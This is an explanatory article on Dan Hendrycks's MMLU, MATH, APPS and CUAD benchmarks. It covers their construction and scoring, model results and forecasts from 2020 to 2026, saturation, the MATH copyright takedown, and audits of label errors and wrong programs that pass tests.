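# Dan Hendrycks's AI benchmarks (MMLU, MATH, APPS, CUAD) and the debate over whether they speed up AI capabilities

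## The four benchmarks: contents, scoring and first results

MMLU, MATH, APPS and CUAD are four tests of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published the tests in 2020 and 2021. MMLU covers academic and professional knowledge, MATH covers competition mathematics, APPS covers programming, and CUAD covers the review of legal contracts. AI companies later began quoting MMLU and MATH scores when they released new models. The tests have since become part of a dispute within AI safety over whether researchers who want safer AI also help companies raise their models' general capabilities by building such tests. General capabilities here means broad competence at typical tasks such as knowledge, reasoning and coding.

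Hendrycks took a doctorate at Berkeley and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His first paper, in 2016, introduced GELU, a mathematical function that governs how strongly the units of a neural network respond to their input. Most leading language models now use it or a close relative. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said that he wrote the paper to learn how to do research, and that he has concentrated on safety ever since. Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) that the moderator at a New York conference in November 2026 said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier.

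A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks have a training set, which models may learn from, and a test set, which researchers keep separate for measuring so that a high score reflects more than memory of the answers. In 2019 the best-known benchmarks for English were GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, and its harder successor SuperGLUE, with eight. In one SuperGLUE task, the model reads a short passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

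Models quickly caught up with the human scores on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. GLUE came out in 2018, and by July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, against 87.1 for people without special training, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). On SuperGLUE, the human score was 89.8. Within months, the model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) reached 88.9. The model in *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) passed the human score by a tenth of a point in December 2020, about nineteen months after SuperGLUE appeared.

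For these tests, Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and they left out anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers. But language models read a great deal of specialist text during pretraining, the long first stage of learning from books and websites. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody had measured how much of that material the models could use.

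### MMLU

MMLU contains 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The difficulty varies widely. One high-school mathematics question requires counting the whole numbers from 25 to 100 (there are 76, and 75 is among the wrong options). A professional-medicine question describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must work out which vessel the operation damaged.

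Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as examples and 1,540 for adjusting a model's settings, and kept 14,079 for the test. (These add up to 15,904, four short of the published total.) They provided no large training set, so a model would need to have learned the material in pretraining. They pointed out that fewer than 5,000 questions from the US multistate bar exam are available, and that nobody could learn the whole of the law from a few practice papers.

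They therefore relied on few-shot testing, in which the tester puts a handful of solved examples into the prompt (the text the model receives) and does no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, had set out the method a few months earlier. An MMLU prompt for GPT-3 began with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions, the new question, and the word "Answer" with a colon.

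A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. To score a model, Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable as its answer. If a model gives A a probability of 30%, B 12%, C 9% and D 5%, and spreads the rest over other tokens, its answer is A, even though the probability of it continuing with something other than A is 70%. Every question therefore gets an answer, and pure guessing scores 25%.

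Later testers often have the model write out the letter instead. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) uses this method because many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, do not provide token probabilities. Published MMLU scores can therefore come from different procedures.

For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported how well people do. Workers without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8% (the human score on SuperGLUE is the same by coincidence). They based this estimate on 95th-percentile scores from the exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. Where they couldn't find such a score, they made what they called an educated guess.

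The 89.8% figure therefore represents a panel of top candidates, each taking only the exam they have prepared for, and an unstated share of it is guesswork. A model that scores 90% across all 57 subjects has probably done better than any individual could, but the estimate for the panel could be off by an unknown number of points. That uncertainty mattered little in 2020, when every model scored far below 89.8%.

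First MMLU results, in percent correct:

| Model | Parameters | Humanities | Social sciences | Science and mathematics | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
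| GPT-3 X-Large | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did about as well as random guessing among four options, while the largest scored 43.9%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest, a score of 43.9% means it knows about a quarter of the answers. By the same calculation, the Mechanical Turk workers knew about an eighth.

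UnifiedQA did better still with a fraction of the parameters, but it was trained and scored differently. Its makers had fine-tuned it, which means they had continued its training on a narrower set of material, here earlier collections of questions and answers. It received no training on MMLU. Because UnifiedQA writes out text, Hendrycks and colleagues took as its answer whichever option shared the most tokens with what it wrote.

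Both models did much better in some subjects than in others. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It also did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people learn elementary mathematics first. Hendrycks and colleagues found that its confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell has, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, but the right answer is 46 (23 pairs).

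### MATH

MMLU has only a few hundred mathematics questions, and a model can get a quarter of them right by guessing. MATH prevents this by requiring the model to produce the answer itself. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

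In a typical easier problem, a boy has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles (one pair) or two marbles of different colours (six pairs), so the answer is 7. Every problem comes with a full worked solution like this, with the final answer inside a marker that prints a box around it.

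The box makes automatic scoring possible. A program finds the boxed answer in the model's output and checks whether it exactly matches the official one after normalization, a set of rules that removes differences in form. The program ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its unit, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. It also accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order, so 4(x+1)(x−1) matches 4(x−1)(x+1). It gives no partial credit and ignores the steps before the box. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which a model reasoned through invalid inequalities but earned full marks because its final answer, 8, was correct.

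The human scores for MATH come from a very small trial. Six university students had one hour, without a calculator, to work on the same 20 problems, drawn at random from the test set. A student who does not like mathematics solved 8 of them, or 40%. Three others solved 13, 14 and 15. The remaining two solved 18, or 90%. One of them had qualified several times for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the other was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who missed two problems through slips in arithmetic. Each problem is worth five percentage points, and a student who solves 18 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Hendrycks and colleagues offered the trial as a rough comparison, and noted that an expert with enough time should in theory get everything right. The trial supports the claim that MATH is hard for ordinary students and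 much easier for champions, but it is too small to establish a fixed "human level" of 90%.

The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored lowest, with eight solved problems in its prompt and no further training. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% under the same conditions. GPT-2, an older model with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest after Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on additional mathematics and then on the MATH training set. It solved around 15% of level 1 problems and around 4% of level 5 problems.

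When the researchers had GPT-2 write a full solution before giving its answer, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, a result that seems strange today. They had expected that written steps could in principle help a model, as they usually help people, because they give it more computation before it must commit to an answer. They attributed the drop to a snowball effect, in which an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from and derails what follows. Correct steps from a human did help, but even when a 0.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 received the whole official solution except the final answer, it answered correctly only about 40% of the time.

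### APPS

Two correct computer programs may have hardly a line in common, so they can't be checked against each other as easily as boxed numbers can. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) therefore ran the programs. Their benchmark has 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. It also has 131,777 test cases, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should produce from it. The model reads a description in ordinary English, 293 words long on average, and writes a program in Python.

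Half of the problems form the training set and half the test set, and the test problems average about 21 test cases each. The problems have three levels of difficulty. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve the introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a text. Interview problems resemble those that companies set for job applicants, and competition problems match the level of the leading school and university contests.

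Hendrycks and colleagues scored the programs in two ways. The test case average is the share of tests that each program passed, averaged over all problems. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passed every test. A program that passes 18 of 20 tests scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second.

The strict measure makes sense because a program that fails on unusual inputs is faulty. The lenient measure can overstate a model's ability, since a program may give the expected output on some inputs without solving the problem. The researchers kept the lenient measure, though they expected that later work might drop it, because strict accuracy was so close to zero in 2021 that it could hide real differences between models.

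The best model they tested was GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the APPS training set. Its results on the test set were as follows.

| Level | Problems | Average share of tests passed | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | 14.68% | 3.90% |
| Interview | 3,000 | 9.85% | 0.57% |
| Competition | 1,000 | 6.54% | 0.00% |
| All | 5,000 | 10.15% | 1.12% |

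By the strict count, GPT-Neo solved 56 of the 5,000 problems and none at the competition level, though its average alone might suggest that it could do a tenth of the work. When the researchers counted the best of five attempts at each introductory problem, strict accuracy at that level rose from 3.9% to 5.5%.

GPT-3, which has more than sixty times as many parameters as GPT-Neo, solved three problems. It was not fine-tuned, and its prompt contained only two solved examples. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, which stop a program from running, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training and test conditions as well as in programming skill.

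Hendrycks and colleagues also scored the models' programs with BLEU, an older measure of how closely a text resembles a reference text, using human solutions as the reference. BLEU scores rose as the problems got harder, even though the models did worse on them, so BLEU was a poor guide to whether a program was correct.

### CUAD

For the other three benchmarks, the researchers could take questions and answers from exams, contests and websites. CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, required new labelling because nobody had published marked-up contracts on a comparable scale. It took a year of work with The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts. In *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) valued the labelling at over $2 million, assuming that a lawyer's time costs $500 an hour.

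CUAD consists of 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students labelled 13,101 clauses of 41 types, chosen because lawyers look for them when they review a contract. These include clauses that name the governing law, forbid a party to compete with its partner, or leave a party's liability uncapped. The students had 70 to 100 hours of training and followed more than 100 pages of written rules, and experienced lawyers checked the results. About 80% of the contracts went into the training set and the rest into the test set.

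The model must highlight, for each type of clause, the passages that a lawyer should read. Hendrycks and colleagues compared each highlighted passage with the official label. They divided the number of distinct words the two share by the number of distinct words that occur in either, and accepted a ratio of 0.5 or more as a match. If the label has 20 distinct words, the model's passage has 24, and they share 16, the ratio is 16/28, or 0.57, and the clause counts as found.

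CUAD scores models on precision and recall rather than accuracy. For any one type of clause, only about 0.25% of a contract should be highlighted, so a model that highlighted nothing would be right almost everywhere. Recall is the share of the important clauses that the model finds, and precision is the share of its highlighted passages that are important. Each highlight comes with a degree of confidence, and a tester who accepts less confident highlights will find more of the important clauses but also get more false alarms. The main score is precision at 80% recall. To calculate it, the tester lowers the confidence threshold until the model has found 80% of the important clauses, then measures the precision.

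Suppose a pile of contracts contains 100 important clauses and a lawyer wants to find 80 of them. The best model, from the DeBERTa family that had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, had a precision of 44.0%. The lawyer would have to read about 182 highlighted passages (80 divided by 0.44), of which 102 would be irrelevant. With BERT-base, a model from 2018, precision was 8.2%, and the lawyer would have to read about 976 passages.

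At 80% recall, a model misses one important clause in five, which is a serious matter in some legal work. At 90% recall, DeBERTa's precision dropped to 17.8% and the other nine models' precision was zero. A lawyer using DeBERTa would therefore have to read about 506 passages to find 90 of 100 clauses. Hendrycks and colleagues still thought that 80% recall might already be enough for some lawyers, and that DeBERTa could save them substantial time compared with reading whole contracts.

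The overall score also doesn't show how much DeBERTa's performance varied by type of clause, from close to the maximum on some types to poor on others. One of the 41 types, restrictions on raising or lowering prices, had no examples in the test set because the random split of the contracts put them all in the training set.

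## Scores and forecasts from 2021 to 2026

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU would probably be an "enduring and informative goalpost" for language models. The best score passed 86% within three years and then hardly changed for another year. MATH looked much harder, with a best score of 6.9% in 2021, but by June 2022 a model could solve half the problems. Professional forecasters had not expected that until about 2025.

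### MMLU and MATH scores

One early gain on MMLU came from more training text rather than a bigger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared two models from the AI company DeepMind, trained with the same amount of computing. Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion but was trained on about four times as much text. With five solved examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. Chinchilla scored above 90% in four of the 57 subjects, including sociology and international law, but did worse than Gopher in four others, including college mathematics and formal logic.

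In March 2023, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 70.0%, and the best model from outside OpenAI had scored 75.2%.

In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, the first score above the 89.8% estimate for human experts. *Gemini* (2023) describes the procedure, which was more elaborate than usual. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the answers agreed, the testers used the most common one. Otherwise they used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 90.0% to 87.3% when both models had 32 attempts, but trailed it by 83.7% to 86.4% with the usual five examples and a single answer.

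Repeated attempts made an even bigger difference on MATH. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, presented Google's Minerva, which had 540 billion parameters. It solved 33.6% of the problems with one solution to each, and 50.3% with majority voting. In majority voting the model writes many solutions, here 64, and the tester takes the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while wrong solutions can end in many different ones. For example, 20 correct solutions out of 64 are enough if each wrong answer appears fewer than 20 times.

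OpenAI went further by training a second model to evaluate the solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of solutions as right, wrong or neutral, and trained the second model on these marks. A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the second model picked one, which was correct for 78.2% of the problems. To have enough training data, the researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested only on the other 500.

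Those 500 problems, now called MATH-500, became a common substitute for the full test, though they give a less precise score. If the 500 are a random sample, a score of 78.2% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with about 1.1 points for the full 5,000 problems.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had reached 73.4% on MATH by April 2024, according to *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 94.8% on MATH-500 for o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering.

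Selected scores, in percent correct:

| Date | Model | MMLU | MATH | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.6 | – | Five examples |
| June 2022 | Minerva | – | 33.6 | Four examples, one solution |
| June 2022 | Minerva | – | 50.3 | Majority vote over 64 solutions |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4 | 52.9 | Five examples (MMLU); four examples, tested by Google in November 2023 (MATH) |
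| May 2023 | GPT-4, fine-tuned | – | 78.2 | Best of up to 1,860 solutions, 500 problems |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 53.2 | Five examples (MMLU), four (MATH) |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0 | – | 32 attempts, with a direct answer if they disagreed |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 73.4 | As listed in *ChatGLM* |
| September 2024 | o1 | 92.3 | 94.8 | One answer; 500 problems (MATH) |

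### Why 40% on MATH did not take 10^35 parameters

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to score 40%. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. The largest GPT-3 model had fewer than 2 × 10^11 parameters.

The estimate can be reproduced from their results for GPT-2. The version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. A fifteenfold increase in size thus added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points between 6.9% and 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, from 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10^35.

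The calculation takes a trend measured over a fifteenfold range of model sizes and extends it through 26 further tenfold increases. It also assumes that developers keep training and using models the same way, and this assumption failed first. Minerva began as PaLM, an earlier Google model with the same 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%, and majority voting accounted for the rest of the gain. Even the smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% with one solution per problem. On the 2021 trend line, that score would have required more than 600 trillion parameters.

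Hendrycks and colleagues already had evidence that training data could make up for a model's smaller size. Before testing GPT-2, they trained it on AMPS, a collection they had made of over 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and about 5 million computer-generated ones. The smallest GPT-2 then scored 5.4% on MATH, slightly above the 5.2% scored by a GPT-3 model that had 130 times as many parameters but had not been trained on AMPS.

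"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" forecast what would happen if trends continued, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms instead of ever larger models. It was right that relying on size alone would be impractical. But the breakthrough it called for was closer than its tone suggested. Minerva kept PaLM's basic design, and its gains came largely from better data, together with written reasoning and voting, two methods that other researchers had already developed.

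### Forecasts and outcomes

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of both the MMLU and MATH papers, commissioned forecasts for the two benchmarks in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark carried a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first predictions with the results:

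| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results also fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions of likely scores. Chinchilla passed their June 2023 MMLU forecast of 63.4% fifteen months early.

The forecast for MATH was too low because of a single paper, in which Google reported Minerva's results on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was giving so little probability to a sudden jump.

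Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the error. But the forecasting group Samotsvety, which Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had no such limit and also expected slower progress. A score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. He recalled that at least one person had called MATH pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

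However, the forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on one test in the contest, which measured whether image classifiers can withstand small changes designed to fool them.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did better. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another platform, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

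The record MATH score under the contest's rules was 69.6%, from the same OpenAI study that reported 78.2%. The higher score was ineligible because the judge had been trained on test problems. The rules also excluded calculators. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, a reader cited a score of 84.3% by a version of GPT-4 that could run programs. Someone who had helped collect the human scores for MATH replied that a program can solve many AIME problems by trying a thousand possible answers, so the test would no longer measure problem-solving.

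Steinhardt thought that a larger model, more training text and fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions had all contributed to the 2023 gain on MATH. He could only guess how much each had added, because OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4's training. Scores on a fixed test show how fast models improve at it, but researchers need comparisons that change one thing at a time to learn why. Comparing PaLM with Minerva comes close, since the two models have the same size and design.

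In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, checked a larger set of predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records across many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

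| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. On the full set, a simple rule that extended the current trend did better than individual forecasters, partly because many of the quantities change slowly. MATH scores changed quickly, and extending their trend in 2021 produced the estimate of 10^35.

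Forecasts for 2025 came much closer on at least one mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and an actual result of 40.7%.

### Saturation

By early 2024, MMLU was near saturation, the point at which the top models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. *ChatGLM* lists scores for the original GPT-4, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their MMLU scores range from 84.7% to 86.8%, and their MATH scores from 52.9% to 73.4%. From the original GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the MMLU score rose by 0.3 points and the MATH score by 20.5.

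Changing only the test procedure had moved Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by 6.3 points, three times the gap between the best and worst of these four models. A small lead on MMLU was therefore weak evidence that one model was better than another. The practical maximum is also below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that the best models did so well on MATH that the benchmark was no longer useful for telling them apart. It instead featured results on AIME, the hardest of the contests from which MATH's problems were taken. Researchers still use the 500-problem version of MATH for other purposes. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, uses it to study whether flaws in a model's written reasoning reveal that its answer is wrong.

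The main tables of language benchmarks in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, *Gemini* and *ChatGLM* include neither APPS nor CUAD. All three use HumanEval for programming, in which a model writes a short Python function from a description. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on it in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.2% in April 2024.

When GPT-4 came out, it still had difficulty with the kinds of problems in APPS. Its rating on Codeforces, one of the contest sites from which APPS drew problems, was below the 5th percentile of competitors. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its HumanEval score alone gave a much more favourable impression of its programming ability.

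None of these results directly measures how useful a model is at work. Contest problems are short and self-contained, while much paid programming consists of changing large programs that other people wrote. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but exams also differ from the work lawyers are paid to do. CUAD does test some of that work, contract review, yet developers chose to report MMLU, which consists of exam questions.

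### The copyright takedown of MATH

In January 2025 MATH became unavailable on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, after Art of Problem Solving (2025), an American company that teaches competition mathematics, asked for its removal. The company had found close matches for more than 10,000 of the 12,500 problems in Alcumus, its online practice system, and suspected that the rest came from there too.

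Some of these problems originated in contests such as the AMC, and the company had permission to use them. It said its own staff had written the rest and all the solutions. One problem in MATH gives two vectors of lengths 3 and 4 and asks for their smallest possible dot product. According to Art of Problem Solving, an employee wrote the problem in April 2019. If so, MATH is partly a collection of teaching exercises, although Hendrycks and colleagues had said its problems came from competitions.

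Hugging Face disabled access to the MATH data but left its description, *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*, online with a link to the takedown notice. The takedown came after the test had become too easy for the best models, and it did not stop researchers from using other copies. On 10 January 2025, for example, a contributor to a testing tool on GitHub recommended a copy hosted under the name of the research group EleutherAI.

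### Harder successors

Several newer benchmarks are meant to restore the room for improvement that MMLU and MATH have lost. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten answers instead of four, which lowers the score for guessing to about 10%, and has more questions that require reasoning. Hendrycks's follow-up, Humanity's Last Exam, contains questions that are difficult even for specialists. The audit *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked each question and its official answer and kept 668 unchanged as a verified set, so scores on that set are not directly comparable with scores on the original exam.

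School competitions have also become too easy for the best systems. The AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

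## Audits and experiments on wrong answers and contamination

A benchmark score can misrepresent a model's ability if the official answers are wrong or if the questions were in the model's training data. Researchers have looked for both problems in these benchmarks. Errors in the official answers are easier to measure because people can check them one at a time, while companies rarely publish their training data.

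### Label errors in MMLU

A label error is a test item whose official answer is wrong, or whose question is too faulty to have one right answer. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option was the official answer. They looked for each question's original source and compared the answers, but could overrule the source. The 5,700 checked questions are called MMLU-Redux.

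From this sample, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. In 33 of them the official answer was wrong, often on easy questions, which suggests that the questions were miscopied from their source. In college chemistry, some multi-line questions had been split in the wrong place, so the end of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included.

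The overall estimate depends heavily on professional law, which accounts for about 30% of all the estimated errors. The subject has 1,534 questions, more than a tenth of the test, and the experts found faults in 18 of the 100 they checked. Because they checked only 100 questions per subject, the 6.49% figure could be off by about one percentage point.

A flawless model would lose points on some of the faulty questions but not on all of them:

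| Type of question | Share of MMLU | What a flawless model would score on it |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 93.51% | Full marks |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | Anything from zero to full marks |
| More than one right option | 1.54% | About half, if it picks between two at random |
| No right option | 0.62% | About a quarter, by guessing |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% | Zero |

The practical maximum is therefore between 93.5% and 98%. If the model also got half of the unclear questions right, it would score about 96%. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% in September 2024, which was already close to this range.

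The ceiling is approximate partly because experts disagree about what counts as an error. Gema and colleagues had three people check the same questions in five subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 for formal logic but 0.64 for human sexuality.

A model could score above the ceiling by memorizing the official answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers saw a possible sign of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. But the models could also have done this without memorization, because most of the faulty questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) have more than one right option, and a model can choose the official one without having seen it before.

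Removing the faulty questions also changed how models ranked. On virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to a tie for first. However, rankings in a single subject are fragile even when the answer key is correct. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the ten models compared on them scored between 86% and 93%, a difference of three questions.

### Inconsistent labels in CUAD

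Nobody appears to have published a comparable error rate for CUAD, but Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) examined it closely for *LexGLUE*, a collection of legal tests, and decided not to include it. They had simplified CUAD by removing the many cases in which a paragraph did not contain the clause in question, and the cases with answers longer than 128 words. The models they trained still scored only about 10–20% on a measure of how many words the model's answer shares with the official one.

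After inspecting the data by hand, they blamed the labels as well as the models. Some of CUAD's 41 clause types call for a short answer, such as a company's name, and others for a whole paragraph. They thought the two kinds needed different models and scoring. Some labels for the parties to a contract contain only the name, while others include the surrounding sentence. Other labels give a role such as "Franchisee" instead of the company's name, or consist of a blank line where the company had removed a name or date before filing the contract.

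Such inconsistencies can cause a sensible answer to be marked wrong, because CUAD's scoring requires a word overlap of at least 0.5 between the answer and the label. If a model highlights a three-word company name and the label is a twelve-word sentence containing it, the overlap is 3/12, or 0.25, and the answer fails.

Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that CUAD probably underestimates what models can do. However, they did not count how many labels have these problems, so nobody can correct the published scores for them. Their own low scores are not comparable with DeBERTa's 44% precision on the original test because they changed both the task and the measure. Some of what they objected to is also part of lawyers' work, such as reading contracts with blanks in them, though a blank is a poor official answer.

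### Wrong programs that pass the APPS tests

In a coding test, a false positive is a wrong program that passes because the test cases are too few or too weak. About a third of the problems in the APPS test set have only two or three test cases, and some of these problems accept only "YES" or "NO" as output. A program that guesses at random passes two such tests a quarter of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked this by hand. They read every GPT-Neo program that had passed all the tests on a problem with two or three test cases:

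| Test cases | Problems | Programs that passed | Wrong programs among them | Rate as published | Share of passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 890 | 12 | 8 | 0.9% | 67% |
| Three | 765 | 6 | 1 | 0.1% | 17% |

The published rates divide the number of wrong programs that passed the tests by the number of problems the model had not truly solved. For problems with two test cases, the denominator is 886, which is 890 problems minus the 4 real solutions. This is a standard definition of a false positive rate and a reasonable way to measure how often a failure passes the tests. On that basis, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that APPS had much less noise than most datasets.

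Someone reading a model's score also needs to know how many of the credited solutions are correct. On the problems with two test cases, GPT-Neo's apparent score was 12 out of 890 (1.3%), and its true score was 4 out of 890 (0.4%). An error rate below 1% therefore tripled the score. Of the 56 solutions credited to GPT-Neo across the whole test set, at least 9 were wrong.

The AlphaCode paper, which DeepMind published in 2022, measured the share of credited solutions that were wrong. Its researchers took 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved, read one passing program for each, and found that about 60% were wrong. The model had made thousands of attempts at each problem, which gives a wrong program many more chances to pass, so the result does not apply directly to a model that gets one attempt. But it does show that the tests accepted wrong programs beyond GPT-Neo's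 handful of successes. On CodeContests, a set that the same researchers built with about 200 test cases per problem, 4% of the passing programs were wrong.

False positives matter less when a model truly solves most of the problems, because they then make up a smaller part of its score.

### Early checks for memorized MMLU questions

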